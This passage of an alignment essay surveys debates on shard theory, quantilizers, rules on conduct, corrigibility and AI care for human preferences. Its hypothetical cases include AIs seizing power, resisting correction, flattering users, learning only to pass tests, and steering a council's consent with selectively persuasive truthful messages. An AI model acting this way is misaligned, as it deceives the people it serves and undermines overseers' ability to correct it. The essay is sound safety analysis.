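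It is less clear that a search made in small steps would stay narrow. Turner sketched, in rough code, an agent that starts with an empty plan, considers five changes to it, and keeps the first one it expects to yield more diamonds. It repeats this until it can find no further improvement. Twenty rounds of picking one change from five can lead to any of 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of changes, although the agent considers only a hundred changes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that considering only two or three plans isn't inherently safe, because those plans aren't random and it matters how the AI came up with them. A very capable AI might think of three plans, all of them extreme.

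### Misjudging a plan and caring about the wrong thing

Even an AI that never fooled itself could do what people would reject, because its concept of welfare could be wrong. For any plan, let V be the AI's rating before it acts, C how well the actual results would match its concept of welfare, and U how good the results would be for people. Then

V − U = (V − C) + (C − U).

The gap V − C is a mistake by the AI's own standard, while C − U is the difference between its concept and what is good for people. Suppose the AI cares only about expressed satisfaction and considers three plans:

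| Plan | V: AI's rating | C: match with its concept | U: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tonic that the AI wrongly expects people to love | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| A campaign that gets everyone to say they are delighted | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Better hospitals | 70 | 70 | 75 |

If the AI examines the tonic more carefully, it will find that people would complain about it, and drop the plan. Turner's argument predicts this and seems right. The AI then chooses the campaign over the hospitals. More checking won't change its mind, because everyone really would say they were delighted. Reflection gives the AI a motive to reduce V − C, but not C − U.

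Shah made essentially this objection. A powerful AI has to select very strongly among possible plans, and if it selects for something slightly different from what people want, the plans will be bad whether or not the AI is trying to impress a grader. Shah's example is an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things that require hard work. The child enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without ever fooling himself.

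Shah is concerned that training may reinforce the wrong thing, not that an AI might lose one of the small candy rules. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing them. Or the trainer might reward the AI for making real diamonds when it was thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and later the AI would fill the universe with clear quartz. An AI's care for humans could come to track their expressed satisfaction in the same way.

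Turner agrees that the content of an AI's values matters, and that a superintelligence that cared mainly about paperclips would be fatal. But Turner thinks that having different values doesn't by itself mean searching for the worst cases. A child who likes mocha isn't looking for drinks that a parent who likes latte would hate. This is true, but an AI can do great harm without looking for outcomes that people hate. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, for instance, isn't trying to minimize the attributes it sacrifices.

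A commenter who defended Turner's view argued that for a grader to work, the AI has to end up wanting high grades and the grader has to withstand anything the AI might try. With direct care, the commenter said, the AI only has to care about the right thing, and it will use its own intelligence to judge plans better. Shah replied that building a reliable grader and teaching an AI the right values are difficult for the same reason. If people can't tell which of an AI's plans are good, they will reward bad ones and teach it the wrong values, and if they can tell, they already have a reliable grader. The commenter agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, but still favoured direct care.

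Turner replies that training requires much less good judgement than grading. A grader has to be right about every plan a very clever agent could invent, while someone teaching an AI to care about diamonds only has to reward it sensibly in the situations that arise, until it is smart enough to protect its own values. That is a large practical advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI learns the right concept. The agent that went to the coin's old location, for example, had received the correct reward every time in training.

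Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thought Turner's objection was really to simple graders that never change, have to evaluate an enormous range of plans, and can't consider whether a plan seems "sketchy". A grader that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them and work just as well, as the fondness for candy survives the loss of a few rules.

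Byrnes also thought that Turner was comparing unlike things. The programmer and the AI each want diamonds according to their own understanding of what a diamond is. When those understandings diverge, the AI thinks it has found a wonderful new way to make diamonds, while the programmer sees it exploiting an edge case. The AI has no internal conflict, but it is still in conflict with the programmer.

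After Byrnes and Turner talked, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing. Turner then specified that the objection applies only to agents whose main or only aim is the grader's score, not to agents that use a grader among other things. This addresses Byrnes's remembered patterns, but the AI and the programmer may still mean different things by "diamond".

### What reflection does to rough influences

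An AI might begin with many rough influences that are active in different situations, none strong enough to control its decisions alone. As the AI became more capable and thought about its own motives, those influences could turn into one goal that it pursued to the extreme. In October 2022, Turner and Soares debated whether this would happen, using diamonds as the test case.

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner described a way to train an AI to make diamonds. Developers would give a pretrained model a series of tasks, from walking to a diamond, to playing chess against itself, to solving difficult mazes, and reward it at the end of each task, when it was near a diamond. Turner expected the AI to come to value diamonds, along with other things, and to protect that value as it got smarter. He later added a note that the aim was never a diamond *maximizer*, because getting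 an agent that ends up, after reflection, optimizing one simple quantity seems "extremely hard and anti-natural".

Soares expected this training to produce a tangle of motives, including understanding the world, using memory efficiently, liking glittery things and wanting to be near diamonds. What became of these motives would depend on how the AI resolved its internal conflicts. He pointed out that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or that they needn't care so much about the ones they can. People also don't always side with their stronger feeling. Someone who loves mocking their opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may side with the unease after thinking it over. Soares saw no reason to expect the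 AI to settle on diamonds.

The same doubt applies to care. An AI whose concern for people was active only in conversation might extend it to everyone after reflection, or dismiss it as a conversational habit.

Turner replied that an AI motivated mainly by diamonds would reject any way of settling its internal conflicts that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds. If influences on its decisions competed only for materials, it could divide the materials between them, for example by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. Turner thought influences would disappear mainly when they directly opposed stronger ones, but agreed that the question needed much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

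Another commenter doubted that every influence would get a share. The influences most closely tied to the AI's planning, such as an interest in science or in power, might guide most of its reflection, and the AI might treat the others as quirks to work around. A person can treat their urge to eat ice cream this way, without deciding that eating ice cream is fundamentally good. On this view, an AI's care for people would be safer if the AI used it when thinking about what sort of agent to become. If care were merely a reflex that made its replies kinder, the AI might learn to plan around it.

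### Would it become a maximizer?

Wei Dai asked Turner whether an AI like this would eventually turn into something like an expected-utility maximizer. Turner thought that a wide range of them would, and didn't find this very worrying. Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, but daydreams about dogs at work and so does worse at everything. It will end up with fewer of both, which gives it a reason to make decisions more consistently. But the agent would choose its new utility function using the values it already has, so it would reject one that it could foresee would lead it to fill the universe with tiny dog-like and diamond-like squiggles.

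This is a big concession, because it means a mature AI might satisfy premise 5 after all. The protection that remains depends on what the AI would dislike about the future it foresees. An AI that cares only about expressed satisfaction could foresee a world in which everyone constantly reports contentment and see nothing wrong with it. An AI with separate influences concerning health, friendship and people's choices would probably dislike something about that world. Having many influences helps most if their errors are unrelated, but if users' approval shaped all of them, they might share the same mistake.

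Dai also worried that the AI might choose its utility function badly or choose one that suited it but not humans, and that competition might force AIs to become more like maximizers before they were ready.

People have long argued that agents in general face some pressure toward maximizing a score. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap and eventually end up where it started, with less money. *Coherence arguments* use cases like this to show that a rational agent should act as though it had a consistent utility function. Shah and others have denied that this makes advanced AI likely to pursue goals in a worrying way. Grace disagrees with them in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Even if she is right, the pressure is toward consistency, and an agent can consistently value a world with a lot of variety in it.

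Shard theorists have not said much about this recently. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* index lists more than forty posts from 2022 and 2023 but only three from 2025, one of which is a call for mentorship applications. One critic complained that shard theorists were ignoring the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from them. The critic thought that ordinary moral concern for other people can develop into thoroughgoing utilitarianism. Some people do reason their way there, but most don't, and few utilitarians act on all of utilitarianism's conclusions. Turner replied that the theory did have a substantial gap, but that it had seemed better to get experimental results first.

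Those experiments looked inside a maze-solving network from the same research as the agent that ignored the coin. Turner thinks they provide strong evidence that trained networks learn a blend of goals, each active in different situations. This supports the account of what training produces, but a small maze-solver doesn't reflect on its goals, so the experiments can't show whether the blend would survive in an AI that did.

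In a LessWrong discussion of how chain of thought (the reasoning that language models write out before they answer) bears on shard theory, one contributor thought the theory describes current language models fairly well. But they predicted that greater intelligence and more reflection would by default turn such a system into something close to a maximizer, for one goal or for whichever goals won a complicated competition. They gave only a brief argument for this prediction.

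When researchers asked present-day language models to choose between outcomes, the models' preferences were surprisingly consistent, and larger models were more consistent. For a harder test, other researchers built ladders of outcomes that should become steadily more valuable. The lowest rung was a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. They then asked models to choose between each rung and a fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the ladder option more often as the rungs get higher, but the models' preferences formed cycles. For example, a model might prefer the fourth rung to the third, the third to the alternative, and the alternative to the fourth.

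The two results are compatible, since preferences can be roughly consistent overall and still contain cycles. Consistency increased with model size, which is some reason to expect more of it in future models. But the models were answering questions about hypothetical outcomes, and a model could answer these consistently without searching for ways to bring about the outcome it most prefers.

In a later essay, Turner argues that predicting disaster requires knowing how an AI will tend to choose among the plans that would serve a goal, not just the range of those plans. Elsewhere, Turner suggests that an AI's mixture of shards need not be perfect, because the stronger its well-aligned shards are, the more human welfare weighs in its decisions. That is true if the content of those shards is roughly right, which it wasn't for the AI that preferred the farmland.

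Peli Grietzer, who worked on shard theory with Turner, argues in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. On this view, people act rationally by fitting their actions to *practices*. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions that develops and sustains itself. An AI that cared for people in this way might resemble a good nurse, who knows what good nursing involves and does the next thing it requires, without ranking every possible state of the ward.

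A practice can also contain a mistaken idea of welfare. Many doctors once withheld cancer diagnoses from their patients out of kindness, which denied them a say in how they spent the time they had left. The doctors were following the standards of their profession, and those standards were wrong even though no one was maximizing anything. But the doctors also kept treating pain, setting bones and delivering babies, so the mistake did much less damage than it would have in an agent that reorganized the world around it.

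## Care that limits conduct, stops short of the maximum or accepts correction

The doctors who hid diagnoses had a wrong idea of kindness, but it governed only how they treated their own patients. Developers might confine an AI's care in a similar way. The care could rule out certain actions instead of setting a goal, favour good plans without requiring the best one, or leave people able to change it. Each approach is meant to limit the damage a slightly wrong concept could do.

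### Ruling actions out

In a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimizes hard enough for a long-term goal that isn't exactly right, the resulting world will be nearly worthless. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build an AI that does this. He wants the next generations of AIs to follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this depends mostly on their motives about actions rather than outcomes.

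An agent with such a motive won't take any action that involves, say, lying. It isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells, so it would refuse to lie today even if it foresaw that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. This difference matters a lot for care. An AI that wanted to minimize harm might lock people up to stop them from hurting each other, while an AI that refused to harm people would not, because locking them up harms them.

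Carlsmith imagines two AIs. One won't seize power partly because doing so would require dishonesty. The other has a slightly different concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. He argues that the second AI may still be safe, because schmonesty may also match honesty in the unfamiliar cases that matter. Similarly, two honest people, Bob and Sally, would disagree about some bizarre hypothetical lies. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, that disagreement makes you a little less sure about Bob, but it isn't a reason to expect him to deceive you.

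Care can take the same form. Suppose the AI from the earlier example refuses to "schmarm" anyone. Schmarming covers injury, theft, threats, fraud and making people homeless, but not steering someone's decisions without their noticing. Leaving that out is a serious mistake about harm, but the AI still won't build its computing centre on the farmland, because that would ruin the town, and it won't blow up a building to get somebody's mother out.

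An imperfect concept of care does less damage when it limits an AI's conduct than when the AI tries to maximize it. Carlsmith compares recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most cat-like image possible. Recognition can work with a somewhat inhuman concept of a cat. Image classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that no person would make, yet they work reasonably well on ordinary pictures unlike the ones they trained on. A limit on conduct resembles recognition, since an honest person makes sure that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds. A search for the highest score heads toward any error in the AI's goal, but an error in a limit matters only when it wrongly permits something the AI wants for another reason.

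Carlsmith adds that even if an AI looked for the "schmonestest" action available, that action probably wouldn't involve taking over the world. A preference for a certain kind of action usually doesn't give an agent a reason to want power, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal gives it some.

### The nearest route around a rule

An AI that only followed rules would be of little use, so developers will also give it goals, and those goals can conflict with the rules. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the result. If an agent's best plan is X and someone adds a penalty P to exclude it, the next-best plan may be an X′ that is as similar to X as possible without triggering P. Similarly, when governments outlaw a profitable scheme, companies often switch to one that barely complies.

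According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the problem should recur when three conditions hold: the agent searches for ways to reach a result, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list every variant of a bad plan, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because an agent that dislikes the centre square has no other square that is almost the centre. But if designers forbid an AI to make people happy with heroin, some other chemical or trick would very likely do much the same thing.

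Suppose the schmarm-averse AI needs the town council's permission for its computing centre. Its concept of schmarming covers bribes, threats and lies, but not months of personally tailored messages in which every sentence is true, and these may work just as well. The AI could end up sending such messages without looking for a loophole, just by ranking its plans by how likely they are to get permission and taking the best one that its concept allows.

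The AI is much more likely to choose a harmful plan if many harmful plans would serve its purpose. Suppose its concept catches 99% of harmful plans and misses the rest at random. If five harmful plans serve its purpose better than the best harmless one, the chance that it rules out all five is 0.99⁵, or 95%. If there are 200 such plans, the chance that it rules them all out is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The misses probably aren't random, though. The AI that ignores hidden influence will miss every plan that relies on it.

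Carlsmith concedes that a slightly wrong concept is a bad thing to rely on to restrain another strong drive, as limits on conduct often must. His main reply is that people can also restrict what an AI is able to do, so that it has few harmful options. He adds that the usual argument predicts that even an AI with perfect human scruples would find a way to take over that those scruples allow, so the difficulty isn't specific to alien concepts. That prediction seems too strong for a rule against harm, because an accurate concept of harm would cover most of what makes a takeover bad and leave the AI far fewer loopholes.

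A limit also needs enough weight. Carlsmith advises against absolute prohibitions because he expects them to make an AI too cautious about breaking them to be useful. But a large enough gain can outweigh a prohibition with finite weight. A penalty that stops an AI from lying for a small gain may not stop it from lying to win control of a country.

The Arbital entry recommends working the other way round, by allowing only familiar, approved kinds of plan instead of listing forbidden ones.

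### Choosing from the top one per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, formalized a similar idea in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her *quantilizer*, an agent that performs a precise form of soft optimization. It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them. It ranks these plans by its own standard and then picks one at random from the top 1%, or whatever fraction its designers have set.

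In the earlier table of a million plans, the AI gave its highest rating to a worthless one. If an ordinary planner is equally likely to pick any plan, its chance of picking the worthless one is one in a million. The quantilizer draws from the 10,000 highest-rated plans, so its chance is one in 10,000. The average welfare of its choice is about 99.5 out of 100, while the AI that always took its top-rated plan got 0.

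The same reasoning works for any distribution. Drawing from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each plan there by 1/q and drops the rest, so no bad plan or group of bad plans can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. This holds even if nobody knows which plans are bad or why. If ordinary plans do k points of unnoticed harm on average, the quantilizer does at most k/q on average. With k = 0.01 and q = 1%, that is one point. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same cap does better by the agent's own standard.

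The best-of-n procedure from the experiments on reward models has a similar cap. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), picking the highest-scoring of N answers multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u (from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best) by N·uᴺ⁻¹. This factor is never more than N, so with N = 100, no answer becomes more than a hundred times as likely. With N = 60,000, the cap offers very little protection.

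Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring games in recordings of people playing. In a pinball game, an agent trained only on the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximized the flawed score. In a game with a hopping robot, learning from the top 1% of human play also worked much better than imitating all of it. In the other two games, quantilizing was somewhat worse than imitation.

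Quantilizers protect people from rare disasters, like the explosion that throws your mother clear of the building, but their guarantee is useless if bad plans are common. If one ordinary plan in twenty works by flattering people, and an AI that cares about expressed satisfaction rates flattery highest, then its whole top 1% could consist of flattery. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users without any extreme search, and a quantilizer might well have gone wrong in the same way.

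Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if ordinary plans can have hidden benefits as large as their hidden harms. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans do 1,000 points of unseen good and another 1% do 1,000 points of unseen harm. Ordinary planners break even on average, but a quantilizer whose top 1% contains only the harmful plans loses 1,000 points every time. In his essay *When to use quantilization*, Carey thinks a fully general autonomous AI would be in this position, because ordinary actions can have enormous downstream effects, good or bad. Only pure imitation would then come with a guarantee.

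Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If a disaster requires two unusual steps in a row, and an ordinary planner would take each one time in a thousand, the ordinary chance of the disaster is one in a million. An AI that quantilizes each step separately could have a one in ten chance of taking each, which makes the disaster 10,000 times as likely. An AI that makes thousands of connected decisions a day would need to quantilize over whole courses of action, and it is much harder to say what an ordinary course of action looks like.

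Another old worry is that an agent content with a "good enough" outcome might achieve it by building a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely do this if ordinary planners rarely do. But as more people hand decisions to powerful AI systems, the quantilizer's cap protects less against that risk.

### What soft optimization costs

The cap applies equally to wonderful and terrible plans. If a person would come up with a certain cure for a disease one time in a billion, an AI that draws from the top 1% of human plans will propose it at most one time in ten million.

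When ratings follow a bell curve, the average plan in the top 1% is about 2.7 standard deviations better than an ordinary one, and the best of a million plans is about 4.9 better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on cautious ways of picking among a model's answers, uses the bound √(2 log N) for how good the best of N draws can be on average, which is about 5.3 for a million plans. If the ratings are accurate, a developer who settles for an average plan from the top 1% gives up nearly half of the gain from taking the best of a million.

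Competition will tempt developers to loosen the setting. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.01% raises the average rating from 2.7 to about 4.0 standard deviations. It also raises the cap, from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold, on how much more likely a rare disaster can become. The developer sees the better ratings at once and may not see a disaster for years. Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that measured scores can be misleading here, since the proxy score kept rising after true quality had begun to fall.

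Carlsmith thinks the demand for AIs that pursue long-term results is the strongest reason to expect ambitious ones, but he doubts that it would produce the AI in the fragility argument. Customers want results over months or years, and nobody is paying for an AI that optimizes the galaxies. They also want AIs that obey instructions, including instructions to stay within the law. An AI could pursue a distant result because somebody asked it to, without caring about the result for its own sake. This seems right about most customers, but one developer who prefers a less restrained system is enough to create one, and a government at war might have reason to prefer it.

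How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply to a comment in Forethought's newsletter. Sampling a hundred answers from a language model and keeping a good one is easy, but nobody has shown how to give an AI that plans for itself a lasting preference for ordinary plans.

### Correction and the growth of influence

If people can fix an AI's idea of welfare as they find mistakes in it, the idea doesn't have to be right at the start. Katja Grace argued that the outcome depends on how fast people correct errors compared with how fast AI's influence grows. She noted that the world already has many agents whose aims don't quite match broad human values, including companies and political movements, and that laws, social pressure and individual campaigns keep most of them roughly in line with those values. Whether such forces would correct AI fast enough is an empirical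 question, and proving that the AI's values are imperfect doesn't answer it.

A toy calculation shows how much it matters whether people correct the AIs' values faster than the AIs gain influence. Suppose the harm done each year is proportional to the AIs' share of influence multiplied by the error in their values, and that their influence starts at 1% and doubles every year. It reaches 100% after between six and seven years. If people halve the error every two years, a tenth of it is left by then, and the yearly harm is ten times its starting level. If they halve it every six months, the yearly harm falls to a hundredth of its starting level over the same period.

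Steven Byrnes argues that an AI that understood and respected people's wish for control would presumably ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could still change course even if it became powerful very quickly. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that an AI that is close enough to corrigible might tend to become more so. Even if it knows your preferences only roughly, it still knows that you would like it to know them better, so it should help you correct it.

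Jeremy Gillen disputes this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares developers with shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Testing quickly reveals leaks and poor handling. Once these are fixed, the tests reveal no more problems, but nobody has learned how the ship will behave in a storm. An AI faces its equivalent of the storm after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Training away a visible fault may teach the AI only to pass the test. Gillen doesn't expect a cooperative AI to help much because, like the researchers, it can't foresee what it will want after so much change.

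In the toy calculation, if a fifth of the error shows no symptoms until the AIs are powerful, the yearly harm ends up at least twenty times its starting level, however fast people correct the rest.

Carlsmith would try to limit how much an AI changes between testing and use. Developers could increase its abilities only while it has no real opportunity to seize power, test it thoroughly at that fixed level, and only then give it more to do. The AI would still meet new situations, but it would be the same system that passed the tests. Gillen's worry would still apply to an AI that keeps learning as it works, as a useful one probably would.

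### Asking and getting a yes

An AI that asks permission also needs the right concept of asking. It has to recognize which steps are irreversible. This is difficult because people can lose control through many small steps that each look easy to undo. It also has to know whom to ask, what to tell them and, most importantly, what counts as consent. An AI that learned about consent from cases in which people said yes might think that a yes is all it needs.

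Suppose the AI that cares about expressed satisfaction wants to run its campaign to make everybody say they are delighted, and asks the council first. Each truthful description of the campaign has a 5% chance of persuading the council. If the AI drafts a hundred different descriptions, and their chances are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one would persuade the council. An AI that is good at predicting the council will send that one. It has then obtained consent by its own standard, but the council would probably be horrified to learn how.

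The trouble here comes from the AI wanting a particular answer. If it didn't mind whether the council said yes or no, it would have no reason to hunt for the persuasive description, and a slightly wrong idea of consent would rarely matter, just as schmonesty rarely matters to somebody with no wish to deceive. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, made a similar point to Robert Wiblin in October 2025. He said that other approaches treat corrigibility as a constraint on a goal such as making the world good, and that the goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction. He would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. But essentially no one had tested the idea in practice, and it would leave no room for the AI to care separately about people's welfare.

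### Fragile values and fragile corrigibility

Carlsmith distinguishes the fragility of value from a second claim that people tend to conflate with it. The second claim is that if some set of motives keeps an AI corrigible in the situations it will face, a slightly different set that produces the same behavior in training would probably lead it to seize power. He finds the arguments for the first claim underdeveloped and knows of no similar arguments for the second. Gillen's essay comes closest to providing one. He tries to list the ways an AI could pass every test and still change under new conditions, and concludes that corrigibility is nearly certain not to last. But he admits that his estimate is a gut feeling and could be biased in either direction.

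The seven-premise argument therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to an AI whose care takes one of these forms. If care only limits conduct, the danger comes from another goal that the AI pursues hard (premise 5), together with a gap in the limit where that goal leads. The gap has to be systematic, or the AI has to have a great many harmful options. For a soft optimizer, the errors that matter are mostly the common ones. It is more likely to produce widespread flattery, which people can usually notice and reverse, than a universe of microscopic smiling faces. For a correctable AI, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 7, that nobody corrects the concept in time. An error that stays hidden until the AI is powerful is still dangerous, and so is an AI that wants a certain answer and is good at getting it.

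These protections last only as long as people keep them in place. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should let an AI optimize the long-term future if its values are slightly wrong and it doesn't accept correction. He would also want to put off trying to build an AI with values good enough for that role. If people gave an AI that role anyway, perhaps because it had behaved well for decades, the original argument would apply in full.

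## Caring about welfare and caring about what people themselves want

So far the AI in the example has had its own idea of what is good for people, and the trouble came from mistakes in that idea. It could instead care about people getting what they want. Someone who buys a record for a friend who loves jazz doesn't need to like jazz or have a theory of why it is good. They only need to find out what she would like, and to want her to have it.

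Making an AI care about what people want, rather than about its own concept of their welfare, turns some dangerous errors into ordinary factual mistakes. An AI has a reason to correct its mistakes about whether a plan fits its own concept (V − C), but no reason to close the gap between that concept and what is good for people (C − U). Suppose the AI never learned that people want variety. If it cares about satisfaction as it understands it, the omission is part of C − U, and more thought won't remove it. If it cares about people getting what they want, the omission is a factual mistake about people, like not knowing that a guest is allergic to nuts. The AI then has a motive to find the mistake, and could do so by asking.

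The remaining gap between the AI's learned concept and people's welfare depends on who counts as "people" and what counts as "wanting". The AI has less to get right here than with Frankena's list of good things, but a mistake about either term could still be serious.

### Pointing at human wishes

Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this. In a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they accept that an AI would not need to learn every human preference separately. Its goal could instead point at humanity and at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. The whole task can't be harder than that one step, which they think humanity could in principle manage one day.

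They add that the shortcut avoids only one problem, how many things people want. Developers would still have to give the AI the right notion of humanity and of what humans are trying to do, using training methods that Yudkowsky and Soares consider far too coarse. They also think it matters more in practice whether the AI lets people modify it when they notice a mistake.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about training. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he points out that natural selection could not have given humans a direct motive to spread their genes, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. An AI will plausibly have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty much earlier in its development, so its motives are more likely to form around them. A language model presumably also learns the concept of "what people want" early. But an AI can have the concept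 without being moved by it, as the con artist shows, and Carlsmith accepts this.

### Helping creatures weaker than yourself

In 2023, Soares argued in an essay that humans inherit broad, inclusive values that AIs would not share by default. Paul Christiano objected in the comments to what he saw as the essay's implication that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He wrote that humans care a little about weaker creatures getting what they want. People care about actual cows, rather than just having a taste for cows that a cow-shaped object might satisfy better. They try not to do things to cows that the cows would find crazy and perverse if they understood.

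Christiano called this kindness. Soares thought the word had too much baggage and used *pseudokindness* to mean care that respects the preferences of existing weaker agents. He agreed that even a tiny amount of exactly the right kind would give people a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but they disagreed about how hard it is to get the right kind. How much weight such care would have is a separate issue.

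Soares argued that the notion of caring about what people want is underdefined. An AI might grant people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would use them in ways that left them alive and well. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. People's preferences could mean the ones they state, the ones their choices reveal, or the ones they would have after much more thought. Soares had no doubt that a very capable AI could work out which of these meanings people would endorse, but he doubted that it would happen to care about that one.

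He also doubted that humans are pseudokind. He might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wants. But he would not pay for that if the same money could give the fish what they want in a way that also led them to learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilization, they would teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. An AI might likewise teach humans about something other than friendship instead of fulfilling their desires.

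Christiano thought that ordinary people would do something simpler and change their approach if the creatures they were trying to help really disliked the help. He allowed that some utilitarians might help people in a way that most of those people would consider as bad as murder. But he thought most helpers would consult the creatures, notice that they don't want to die, and not kill them.

Soares answered that he was imagining creatures whose preferences are not very consistent, who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have agreed to go, rather than creatures who disliked the help. Suppose an AI offers to take over some of the hundred decisions that a person makes each week. Each one it takes over saves the person 1 point of effort, but giving up *d* decisions at once feels like a loss of *d*²/10 points, compared with what the person is used to. Giving up five decisions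 gains 5 points and loses 2.5, so the person agrees. If the person gets used to each change before the next offer, then after twelve such offers the AI makes sixty of the decisions. If it had proposed all sixty at the start, the person would have compared a gain of 60 with a loss of 360 and refused.

Christiano replied that he was asking whether an AI that tried to help creatures about as coherent as humans would bring about something they considered as bad as death. He was not claiming that the AI would work out anyone's ideal preferences. People who try to respect someone's preferences usually respect that person's autonomy and current wishes, and he thought this was enough to avoid killing everyone.

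Soares still thought it would be easy to wreck people by giving them power before they were wise. He said many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. Another commenter answered that a helper worried about this could leave the weaker creatures alone, and asked why caring about someone's preferences couldn't include caring about how they want to reflect on those preferences. Vladimir Nesov suggested leaving people and their surroundings alone as a first approximation, with some resources of their own, and then working out which outside influences would not corrupt them.

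Christiano seems right about killing, because even a crude way of consulting people would reveal that they don't want to die. The exchange moved Soares a little in this direction, and he came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would warp people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. But leaving people alone is hard once AIs run much of an economy. The goods they make and the news they choose are then part of everyone's life, and withdrawing them suddenly would also do harm.

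### Words that might not survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, had a different objection. He thought "kindness" might mean something reasonable to an AI with roughly human abilities but stop making sense as the AI became far more powerful and thought harder. He expected the same to happen to people's wish for a continuous stream of consciousness once they could copy themselves and edit their memories.

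He worried about each word in "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents." He could imagine concluding that it would be kinder not to favor the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could have existed. He didn't know what it means for a rat to want something, and an AI might be just as unsure what humans want. An AI that kept some concern for human-like minds might prefer an idealized version to the humans who exist. He speculated that a language model's idealized version might be a mind much better at producing internet text.

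Christiano thought Habryka was predicting that reflection would make people impartial between existing creatures and possible ones, as utilitarians often are. He doubted that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures, however long they thought about it. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed. He said he might accept ceasing to exist if the resources could do more good elsewhere, but he would want to preserve people who preferred to go on living.

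Habryka said his point was not about impartiality. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that people today do nothing for the gods in the sky. This doesn't feel harsh to us, because we no longer think those gods exist. A more capable AI might come to regard "what humans want" in the same way.

Another commenter argued that an AI that felt anything like kindness would steer its own reflection away from conclusions it would find horrifying. Habryka replied that the conclusions would horrify him, not the AI. He had seen acquaintances reason their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter, a process that horrified him but not them.

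Another reply to Habryka was that some options will be good under most of the things that "preferences of weak agents" could turn into. The reply works well if the uncertainty is about what "preferences" means, since being alive, healthy and in charge of your own affairs is likely to serve your stated wishes, the wishes your choices reveal, and the wishes you would have after more thought. It is much weaker if the AI no longer gives existing people any special place, because the AI would then have no particular reason to ask them what they want.

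### Seven readings of "free people getting what they want"

In the 2025 material, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI comes to prefer "free people getting what they want", and they list seven things it might then do. These are illustrations, not predictions. The table considers how people would answer if the AI honestly described its plan, and whether asking them would stop the AI from carrying it out.

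| What the AI does | What people would say | Would asking prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants anyone's wishes, within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | Almost everyone would refuse to let one person's wish kill the rest | Yes, if the AI asks everyone a wish affects |
| Keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and grants each of them limited wishes | Most would refuse to live apart, but would approve of their own wishes | It would prevent the separation, but only some of the wishes that ruin the wisher |
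| Builds a small world that satisfies every apparent desire, including spite and revenge | The targets of the revenge would object | Mostly, if the targets can say no |
| Governs for ever by the values of the 2020s | Some people alive today would agree, but later generations would object | Only if the AI keeps asking |
| Lets humanity change, but steers the change towards its own strange preferences | They would refuse beforehand and probably approve afterwards | Only if the AI asks beforehand, and about the steering itself |
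| Counts nearly all living things equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, which are tiny and very numerous worms | Humans would object, and the worms couldn't answer | No, because human answers would hardly count |
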